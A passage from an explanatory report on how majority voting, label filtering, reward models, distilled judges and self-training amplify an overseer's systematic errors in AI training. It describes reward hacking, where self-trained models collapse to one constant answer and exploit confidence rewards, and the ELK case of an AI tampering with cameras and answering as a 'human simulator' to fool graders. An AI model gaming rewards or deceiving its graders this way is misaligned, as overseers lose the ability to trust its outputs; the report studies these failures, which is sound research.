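To see why accuracy rises before it falls, consider adding two overseers to a panel of $2n-1$. They can change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them join the losing side. If each overseer is right on an item with probability $a$, the panel's chance of being right on it changes by

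$$\binom{2n-1}{n}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^n\,(2a-1)$$

The last factor makes this positive on ordinary items and negative on misleading ones. Because $a(1-a)$ is 0.09 on ordinary items and 0.24 on misleading ones, close votes become rare much faster on ordinary items as panels grow. A few extra overseers remove nearly all errors on ordinary items, and after that, adding more mainly makes the panel wrong more often on misleading items.

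For the same reason, a small panel can improve accuracy where a fully consistent model would reduce it. When 25% of items are misleading, one overseer is right 77.5% of the time, a panel of five 82.3%, and the model 75%. In this example, a panel of three is more accurate than a single overseer as long as fewer than 60% of the items are misleading.

*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) analysed repeated calls to a language model on a mix of easy and hard queries and found the same rise and fall. This happens when the accuracies on the two kinds of query sum to more than 1 (here they sum to 1.3) and enough of the queries are hard. If they sum to less than 1 and few queries are hard, performance falls first and then rises.

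The limit qualifies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more than half the time. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors judge from the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches, as the jury grows, the chance that this evidence is not misleading, which is 0.80 in the example.

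Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave AI judges the record of a coding agent's work and asked whether it met one stated requirement. They measured correctness against human annotations. When they ran the judge GPT-OSS-120B nine times on each item, it was usually right on 80.2% of the requirements and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the requirements it usually got wrong, majority voting lowered accuracy from 10.5% with a single verdict to 6.5% with three votes and 2.4% with seven. Compared with a single verdict, the judge's overall score was 0.6 points higher with three votes, but 0.1 points lower with five, 1.3 lower with seven and 3.6 lower with nine.

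This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the decline. The voting test used only about 170 coding requirements, and the overall score averages four categories of unequal size, so a few verdicts in a small category can change it noticeably. The other five judges all scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher on the coding items with nine votes than with one, so voting usually helped. Two of them also did slightly worse with nine votes than with seven.

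Voting changes little when an AI judge already repeats itself. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on a legal-document task with 30 targets and found that taking the majority of three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. One of the models gave the same answer all twelve times on every target.

A developer who chooses the number of votes by how consistent the verdicts are can therefore end up with a larger panel than the most accurate one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 verdicts per question from AI judges and found that the majority verdict kept getting more reliable with more trials, with diminishing returns beyond about 20. In the worked example, accuracy would have started falling well before that point.

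### The attenuation paradox

Psychologists found a related problem in examinations, where raising a test's reliability can, under some conditions, lower its validity. Jane Loevinger drew attention to this in 1954 and named it the *attenuation paradox*. It is a paradox because noise weakens, or attenuates, a test's correlation with its criterion, so one would expect a more reliable test to be more valid. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the discovery to a 1945 paper by Harold Gulliksen.

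Reliability here means *internal consistency*, the extent to which people who do well on one item of a test also do well on the others. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, considered a test whose items are all equally difficult. If the items correlated perfectly, each person would pass all of them or fail all of them, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. Such a test separates people above a certain level from those below it, but it cannot distinguish an average student from an excellent one if both are above that level. Less consistent items produce scores in between, because an average student passes some of them and an excellent student passes more.

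Tucker found that scores on a 100-item test correlated best with ability when the correlation between items was below 0.3. Under his assumptions, if half of the examinees pass each item, the correlation with ability peaks at about 0.97, when items correlate at about 0.2. The test's internal consistency is then already 0.96. Raising it to 1.00 with perfectly correlated items lowers the correlation with ability to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. This is consistent with the square-root rule, which sets only an upper limit on the correlation with ability.

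A model that returns only the overseer's more common verdict loses information in a similar way to Tucker's test. The overseer splits 60 to 40 on misleading items and 90 to 10 on ordinary ones, so the split is some guide to how far to trust a verdict, and the model discards it. The number of items a student passes is likewise a guide to ability, but when the items are perfectly correlated, it no longer separates an average student from an excellent one.

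But Tucker's case differs from the overseer's in two ways. First, Tucker's items contain no systematic error. Even the all-or-nothing test loses validity only because its scores become too coarse, and it never ranks a weaker student above a stronger one, whereas the overseer's model puts the worse answer first on every misleading item. Second, internal consistency is agreement between different items on one test, whereas the overseer's agreement with herself is between repeated verdicts on the same item.

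The paradox in testing also depends partly on the choice of statistic. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure for a test with such scores. Using a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, he still found the paradox, but over a smaller range, and he thought that people often exaggerated its extent in real tests. Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Tucker himself considered it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high". These reservations do not apply to the overseer's model, whose loss is a plain count of wrong verdicts. But Lord also objected that a single validity coefficient averages together very different information about different examinees, and this does apply to the model, whose accuracy of 0.80 is an average of 1.00 on one kind of item and zero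 on the other.

Internal consistency can also rise at the expense of validity when a test covers several things. If an entrance exam for engineers tests algebra and drawing, dropping the drawing questions may make the remaining questions more alike but the exam a worse predictor of success. Partly for this reason, *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, rejects the checklist's practice of assessing reliability first and validity last. According to *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, the apparent conflict between reliability and validity arises because Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, tends to underestimate reliability. A varied set of questions can have a low alpha and still give stable scores.

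Repeated errors can raise internal consistency too. Zhu reported a coefficient of 0.522 for an AI judge's verdicts on science answers. When Zhu scattered errors independently at the same rates, the coefficient fell to an average of 0.470. The judge's real errors clustered on certain questions and answers, which made it look more consistent.

### What the example assumes

The model in the example returns only the verdict the overseer is more likely to give. Models that keep her probabilities retain some of the information this one discards. The example model also predicts her more likely verdict perfectly, which a real model would not.

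The example also assumes that she usually misjudges the misleading items. If she were right on 60% of them instead of 40%, her accuracy would be 0.84 and the model's would be 1.00, because her usual verdict would be correct on every item. The model's accuracy jumps when she passes 50% on the misleading items. Going from 49% to 51% raises her overall accuracy only from 0.818 to 0.822, but raises the model's from 0.80 to 1.00.

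Her overall accuracy and her agreement with herself don't show which case applies. A second overseer might always be right on half of the items and right 60% of the time on the other half. Her accuracy would be 0.80 and her agreement with herself 0.76, the same as the first overseer's. But a model of her usual verdicts would be right every time. It would agree with her on only 80% of items, compared with 84% for the first overseer and her model, even though it is the more accurate model.

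Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, calculated how tightly accuracy and self-agreement constrain the accuracy of a majority vote. With accuracy of 0.80 and self-agreement of 0.76, majority-vote accuracy could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.00 as the number of votes grows without limit. The range is much narrower for small panels. If someone collects two verdicts per item and knows the correct answers, then, ignoring sampling error, a majority of three is certain to beat a single verdict when pairs with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In this example the proportions are 24% and 8%, so the condition holds. In experiments on two standard language tasks, Liu also observed a model with lower single-call accuracy overtake another after voting.

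The panel results in the example assume that the same items mislead every overseer. If each misleading item affected only a random third of overseers and the rest were right 90% of the time, a randomly chosen overseer would be right on it about 73% of the time, and a large enough panel would almost always be right. Whether that happens depends on where the overseers' errors come from, and Goldberg's 29 clinicians seem to have shared theirs.

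## How AI training builds a model of its overseer

The model in the worked example returned one fixed verdict for each item. Real training moves toward that consistency in stages. Developers collect the overseer's judgments, clean them, fit a model to them, obtain the model's scores or verdicts, and sometimes train the next model on those verdicts. Several of these stages remove noise. But developers can't distinguish the overseer's bad habits from good ones using only the overseer's judgments, so they need other information, such as known correct answers, to reduce systematic error.

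### Collecting and cleaning labels

The overseer in the earlier example is right on 90% of ordinary items and 40% of misleading ones, and one item in five is misleading. If a company collects more of her verdicts, it can estimate her habits more precisely, but about 20% of the labels will still be wrong.

The company could take majority votes, which improve the labels on ordinary items and worsen those on misleading ones. It could also keep only the items on which all raters agree, since any disagreement means at least one rater is wrong. The table shows the effect of this second rule, assuming that raters judge independently and have the same error rates.

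| Raters who must agree | Items kept | Misleading share of kept items | Correct labels overall | Correct labels on misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 100% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 14% | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 64% | 9% | 93% | 23% |
| 5 | 49% | 4% | 97% | 12% |

The labels improve overall, partly because raters disagree more often on misleading items, so the filter removes more of them. But the remaining labels on misleading items are more uniformly wrong, so the model is trained on fewer examples of an overseer judging such items correctly.

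The filter works worst on the errors that raters share most often. If each rater were right on only 10% of misleading items, two raters would agree on 82% of them, the same rate as on ordinary items. Misleading items would still make up 20% of the data after filtering, and only about 1% of their labels would be correct.

### Reward models

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the overseer prefers one answer to the other:

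$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the overseer's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that, among many pairs that look alike to the model, she prefers the first kind of answer in a share $p$ of cases. With $d$ for the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

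The derivative of this loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60/40 split of preferences becomes a reward gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and a 90/10 split becomes a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. In the worked example, an ideal reward model scores the right answer 2.20 higher than the wrong one on ordinary items, but scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher on misleading ones. The gap favors whichever answer the overseer usually prefers, and it grows as she prefers that answer more consistently.

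A well-calibrated reward model therefore preserves her hesitation as a small gap between the two answers' scores. A developer could send pairs with small gaps to a person for a second look, although a small gap can also mean that the two answers are about equally good.

Cleaning the labels weakens this warning. If $k$ independent raters must agree before an item enters the data, the odds of one verdict over the other become $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^k$, and the gap becomes $k$ times as large. Requiring three raters to agree widens the gap on misleading items from 0.41 to 1.22, as if a single overseer had preferred the wrong answer 77% of the time.

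The choice of loss can remove it altogether. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained some of their scoring models with a *hinge loss*, which penalises the model until the preferred answer leads by a fixed margin, in their case 1, and then stops. The expected loss is

$$p\max(0,\,1-d) + (1-p)\max(0,\,1+d)$$

This is lowest at $d = 1$ for any $p$ between one half and 1, so a 60/40 split and a 90/10 split produce the same gap.

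Even when the scores preserve the hesitation, the step that acts on them may not. A program that generates two answers and keeps the one with the higher score treats a gap of 0.41 exactly like a gap of 2.20, so it picks the wrong answer on every misleading item. In reinforcement learning the effect is a matter of degree, because developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. If $\pi_0$ is that starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write it, is

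$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that a right and a wrong answer start out equally likely and the wrong one's reward is higher by $\ln 1.5$. Training changes the odds in favour of the wrong answer to $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy chooses it over the right answer 60% of the time, as often as the overseer does. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 98% of the time.

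### Distilled judges

When the overseer is an AI system, a developer can build a *distilled judge* by training one model, the student, to reproduce the verdicts of a strong language model, the teacher.

The simplest kind of distillation copies only the teacher's verdicts. Developers can set a language model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. A teacher that gives "A is better" a probability of 60% will then return that verdict every time, and the student's training data will not record the other 40%. The student may still be unsure about some items because it cannot predict the teacher's verdict, but this does not reflect the teacher's own uncertainty. Sampling the teacher repeatedly at a higher temperature preserves the split. With either method, the data does not show which of the teacher's usual verdicts are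 wrong, though a student may not learn some of these errors and so become more accurate than its teacher.

Another method also trains the student on the teacher's written reasoning, so that it learns to write an analysis before its verdict. The student can pick up useful checks this way, such as redoing a calculation, but it can also pick up bad rules. If the teacher writes "Answer B sounds unsure, so it is less helpful", the student can learn to rate unsure-sounding answers as less helpful, whatever the topic.

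Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on a measure they call *bias sensitivity*. They took pairs of answers that a judge had ranked correctly, added an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone in the worse answer, and counted how often the verdict became wrong. A judge first trained on GPT-4o's reasoning had a bias sensitivity of 10.8%, compared with 14.3% for one first trained on verdicts alone. Both then received the same further training. The benefit depended on which model supplied the reasoning. With reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash, bias sensitivity was 14.1%, almost no better than with verdicts alone.

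That further training was reinforcement learning towards labels, the third method. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and gets 1 point if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels on some type of item split 60/40 in a way the judge cannot predict. A judge that gave each verdict as often as it occurs in the labels would average $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points, while one that always gave the more common verdict would average 0.60. So this reward favours always giving the more common verdict, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss favours calibrated probabilities, here 60/40.

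*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods to train a judge from an open model with 8 billion parameters. The judge first learns from written evaluations that include a scoring guide, reasoning and a verdict. It then learns to prefer a stronger teacher's verdicts to its own current verdicts or those of a weaker judge. The pairs of verdicts at this stage include cases that differ in irrelevant ways, such as the order or length of the answers, so that the judge learns to ignore these differences. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a "consistency reward".

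That stage aims to stop the judge from contradicting itself, for instance by scoring one answer higher than another and then calling them a tie in a direct comparison. The formula rewards the judge for matching reference scores, not simply for agreeing with itself. In a direct comparison, it gives 2 points if the verdict fits the two answers' reference scores and none otherwise. For a numerical score, it gives up to 2 points, depending on how close the score is to the reference. The judge becomes consistent by matching a consistent set of reference judgments, so any systematic error in them becomes part of the training target.

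Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with human annotators, which rose from 69.63% for the original model to 76.83%. Consistency between scores and direct comparisons rose from 60.59% to 65.52%. Without the last stage, agreement with the annotators was 74.50%, so here training for consistency also brought the judge closer to people. Agreement with annotators is better evidence of validity than consistency is, because the annotators' verdicts did not come from the teacher, although annotators can have their own biases. Neither figure measures what a policy would learn from training against the judge, which other researchers have tested with distilled judges.

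### Training on a model's own majority verdicts

Developers can also use a model's verdicts to train the next version of the same model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a language model mathematics problems without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer served as the label. A solution earned 1 point if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise. After each update, the new version labeled the next batch of problems.

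At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers. With each of the three sets of training problems, the model's accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled at its peak, and with two of them the peak matched that of training on correct answers. When the model trained on the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the share of solutions that gave the majority answer suddenly rose. By then the model was writing nearly random text and ending it with the same answer to almost every problem.

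A model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that reached this state after 846 steps. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the correct answer, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel.

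He et al. later trained a different model on the same DAPO problems. The majority-vote reward again kept rising while the share of correct rewards and test accuracy fell. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the share of correct rewards in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. also tuned four training settings for each of five self-generated rewards. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

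The same review helps explain why accuracy rises. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose that 6 of 32 solutions agree on a wrong answer, 2 reach the right one, and the other 24 give 24 different wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but those 24 solutions correctly get no reward, so three quarters of the rewards are correct. This protection disappears as training makes the solutions more alike, until all 32 give the same wrong answer and every reward is wrong.

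The formula for the best policy shows how quickly this could happen. A solution that matches the majority scores exactly 1 point more than one that doesn't, so a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues proved that the probability tends to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. Whether the answer is correct makes no difference, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had also pointed out.

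He and colleagues then trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward for confidence instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured. On two it replaced a wrong answer with the right one, and on one it did the reverse.

Training on wrong labels does not always harm performance on other problems. In one experiment, a model trained on six problems for which the most rewarded solution was usually wrong went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions for successful training without labels as unsettled, and asks whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a component. Errors in different directions would largely cancel, as noise does, while a shared error would accumulate. The number of problems also seems to matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*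 (2026) cites a finding that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led the model to exploit the reward on 512 or more.

When Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels before training, using the original model's majority answers, training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. The fixed labels still contained the original model's systematic errors, but the policy could no longer change the labels by making its answers more alike. But freezing the source of the reward does not always help. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy exploited a frozen measure of its confidence after about 100 steps, while a version that updated with the policy kept working for all 150 steps of the run.

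### Adding information from outside

Two overseers could give identical verdicts, one because the preferred answers are better and the other because of a prejudice. Majority votes, agreement filters, Bradley–Terry fitting and temperature-zero verdicts would produce the same model from both. These steps can change how often a systematic error appears in the data or how large a gap it produces, but they cannot identify it as an error.

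Verifiable answers can help filter a judge's training data. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model analyse what a user wanted and the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then give a verdict. They kept the analysis for training only if the verdict matched a human label. For questions with known solutions, such as school mathematics, the teacher judged whether an answer was correct, and they kept its judgment only if the solution confirmed it. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge scored 63.06 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers, compared with 23.23 for the model it started from. Its training differed in several other ways too, so the filter may explain only part of the gain.

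The filter is only as accurate as its labels. If the rater who dislikes hedges had supplied them, the filter would have discarded most of the analyses that correctly favoured a hedged answer. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for open-ended questions has a related weakness. It treats the majority verdict of three AI judges as the truth, so a score measures agreement with those judges, including in any errors they share.

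A small amount of checking can also stabilise self-training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to vet the majority answers. One of its models averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. In another study, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random.

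Debiasing data adds a different kind of information, a decision about which features should not count. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained subtle mistakes and had a feature that tends to sway judges, such as confident wording, length or attractive formatting. GPT-4o then compared each one with the good answer, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of cases in which the good answer no longer ranked higher. Two human experts checked 100 of the remaining pairs and judged that the original ranking still held in 96.

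After training that included these pairs, the bias sensitivity of a judge that writes out its reasoning fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without them reduced it only to 20.7%. The judge's accuracy on the original pairs barely changed, from 71.8% to 72.1%. For a scoring model with a hinge loss, adding the pairs lowered bias sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%. However, the reasoning judge agreed with the JudgeBench labels less often when trained with the added pairs (49.7%) than without them (53.4%).

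Accuracy on unaltered pairs would not have revealed the need for this training. Two existing reward models in the study were about equally accurate on those pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their bias sensitivities were 11.4% and 23.3%.

The method can correct only the biases that someone thought to put on the list, and it may overcorrect. The retrained judge was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs, 5.3 points more than on the originals, but a judge that ignored the added features should do equally well on both. Rewriting may have made the flaws in the worse answers easier to spot, but the judge may also have learned to count confidence or length against an answer, which would be a new systematic error. Adding the same features to the better answers instead would help show which explanation is right.

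## Whether a model can learn to avoid its overseer's errors

Verifiable answers and debiasing data correct an overseer's errors with information from outside her judgments. A capable enough model might not need this help. If it can already recognise a wrong date, it might learn from the overseer's labels that the task is to prefer accurate answers, and do that better than she does. But it might instead learn to predict her labels, including the mistaken ones.

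Training on an overseer's labels alone favours predicting her mistakes, as long as they are predictable. Take the overseer from the worked example, who is right on 80% of all items. Suppose that a model can always recognise the correct answer but can't tell which items mislead her. Its lowest possible average log loss is 0.50, which it reaches by giving the correct answer a probability of 80% on every item. Its more probable verdict is then always right. If it also learns to spot the misleading fifth of the items, it can lower its loss to 0.39 by giving the correct answer the probability that she picks it, which is 90% on ordinary items and 40% on misleading ones. It then predicts her labels better, but its more probable verdict is wrong on every misleading item, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

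An error that the model can't predict from the input acts as noise in its training data, even if the overseer makes that error every time she sees the same item. A more capable model may find a pattern that predicts the error.

### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose that an overseer gives higher scores to longer answers. With $a$ for the substance of an answer and $\ell$ for its length in hundreds of words, her scores follow

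$$s = a + 0.5\,\ell + \varepsilon$$

One explanation is that length is valuable, perhaps because users want detail. The other is that length misleads her. In the earlier notation, where $q$ is true quality and $b$ is systematic error, the two hypotheses are

$$H_1:\; q = a + 0.5\,\ell,\quad b = 0 \qquad\qquad H_2:\; q = a,\quad b = 0.5\,\ell$$

An answer of 200 words with a substance of 6 gets an average score of 7, and one of 600 words with a substance of 5 gets 8. If $H_1$ is true, the long answer is better by one point. If $H_2$ is true, the short one is better by one point. But both hypotheses predict the same scores with the same noise, so for any set of labels $D$, Bayes' rule gives

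$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Her labels determine only the sum $q + b$, so a million more of them would not change the odds. The same holds for every other way of dividing the 0.5 between quality and error, including $q = a - 0.5\,\ell$ and $b = \ell$, where length makes answers worse and she rewards it anyway.

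Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* makes a broader argument of this kind about inferring what people want from what they do. It argues that even with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows in general how to extract a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. A perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces her behaviour, even though greater accuracy usually makes a model better. To make better decisions than she does, a system needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard.

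Christiano observed that existing models of mistakes tend to be very simple, such as random choice with a bias towards better options. The Bradley–Terry formula, a model of this type, can account for a rater who occasionally picks the worse answer, but if she usually picks the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the fitted reward for length goes up. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

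### Why simplicity does not settle it

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that this doesn't work for inferring what an irrational person wants from her behaviour. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the author of *Judgmental Bootstrapping*.) They describe a person by a *reward function* $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$.

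Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and outputs $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that fit everything a person does:

- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does, and she always gets it right.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always gets it wrong.

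Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the overseer's behaviour can reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three extreme explanations need only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum. A reasonable explanation also has to separate her wants from her biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in a reasonable explanation adds almost nothing to its length, but the new explanation attributes the opposite wants to her.

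The result is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they rely on the claim that no reasonable language would have this property. The conclusion is plausible even without a theorem for the overseer who likes length. $H_1$ is simpler because it has no error term, and a developer who treats her approval as the definition of quality has adopted $H_1$.

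Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring wants requires *normative assumptions*, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. They note that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share many such assumptions. With one of these in place, new evidence can separate the two hypotheses about length:

| Extra evidence | If length is valuable | If length misleads her | Assumption |
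|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pads an answer with repetition and marks the repeated passages before she scores it | The padded answer still scores higher | The advantage disappears | She judges better when she can see the padding |
| Users attempt a task with answers of equal substance, some short and some long | Long answers help more | Long answers help no more than short ones | Answers are for helping users with the task |
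| A developer asks her whether length should count | She says yes | She says no | Her stated standard overrides her scores |

Each row adds something besides more scores of the same kind, and would fail if its assumption were wrong. For instance, the overseer might say that length should count because she has never noticed that it sways her.

### From copying errors to maximising them

In item 20 of his "List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns a wrong description of what people want. He adds that perfectly learning and maximising the rewards that human operators assign "kills them". *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes and discusses the item.

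The item makes two claims. The first is that a perfect model of the ratings contains the raters' systematic errors, which follows from the definitions because the ratings determine only $q + b$. The second is that maximising the ratings would be lethal. This also requires that the highest-rated outcomes include disastrous ones that raters mistake for good ones, since a systematic error such as a preference for long answers would not be lethal by itself.

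*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the further premise holds. An AI model predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain the information that the cameras are compromised. But if people train it to answer questions and grade its answers from the footage, it can get a perfect score by answering as a person watching the footage would. Researchers call a model that does this a *human simulator*.

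### Weak-to-strong generalization

The arguments so far concern a model that fits its labels as closely as possible. Real models train on limited data for a limited time, and they have already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Goldberg's models beat their judges by removing noise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether, in practice, a strong model would also avoid a weak supervisor's systematic errors.

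They worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. First they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor, and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

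$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Improvement from other methods |
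|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80%, for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
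| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | About 30–40% with extra training on the answers and a stopping point chosen with correct labels |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues suggested that a strong model already represents many tasks well, so the supervisor only has to indicate which one to do. The large improvement on language tasks came from an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. This loss helps only when the student's predictions are better than the supervisor's.

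The results were weakest for training a reward model, the task closest to this report's subject. The "correct" labels were human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched a model trained on those preferences, including any preference for long or confident answers.

### Which errors the students copied

Burns and colleagues found that students imitated some of their supervisors' errors. Students often agreed with the supervisor on more items than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point added about 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered on language tasks and 5 on preference prediction.

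The worked example suggests one way this rise and fall could happen. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Learning which answers are correct reduces the loss by 0.19, and then learning which items mislead the overseer reduces it by another 0.11. If training makes the larger reduction first, the model goes through a stage in which its more probable answer to each item is correct.

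In a more controlled experiment, Burns and colleagues took one model's internal features for a set of science questions. They built supervisors that used only some of the features and students that used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's verdicts exactly. The students did little better than their supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same number of errors, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of one of the reproducible supervisors. Students trained on these labels were about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so they had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

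The researchers also varied which labels were wrong while keeping the number of errors constant. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Language models can detect length very easily, and an overseer biased by length makes similar errors.

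Burns and colleagues found, however, that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. They suggested that it may be hard for large models to imitate the particular mistakes of small ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

### Later explanations

Theorists have since tried to explain why a student can beat its teacher. Several of them use a bound that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) attributes to Charikar and colleagues:

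$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

*Misfit* is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels after training, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. Such analyses often assume that the student can represent the correct answers.

The overseer who likes length is an example of what the bound implies. Suppose that length, measured from its average, has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to substance, and that it really does mislead her. Leaving noise aside, her mean squared error is $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1$. A student that can represent substance but not length fits her scores best by predicting $a$, which gives it a misfit of 1 and an error of zero. A student that can represent both predicts $a + 0.5\,\ell$, so its misfit is zero and its error is 1, the same as hers. The first student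 is more accurate than the overseer because it fails to reproduce the part of her scores that depends on length.

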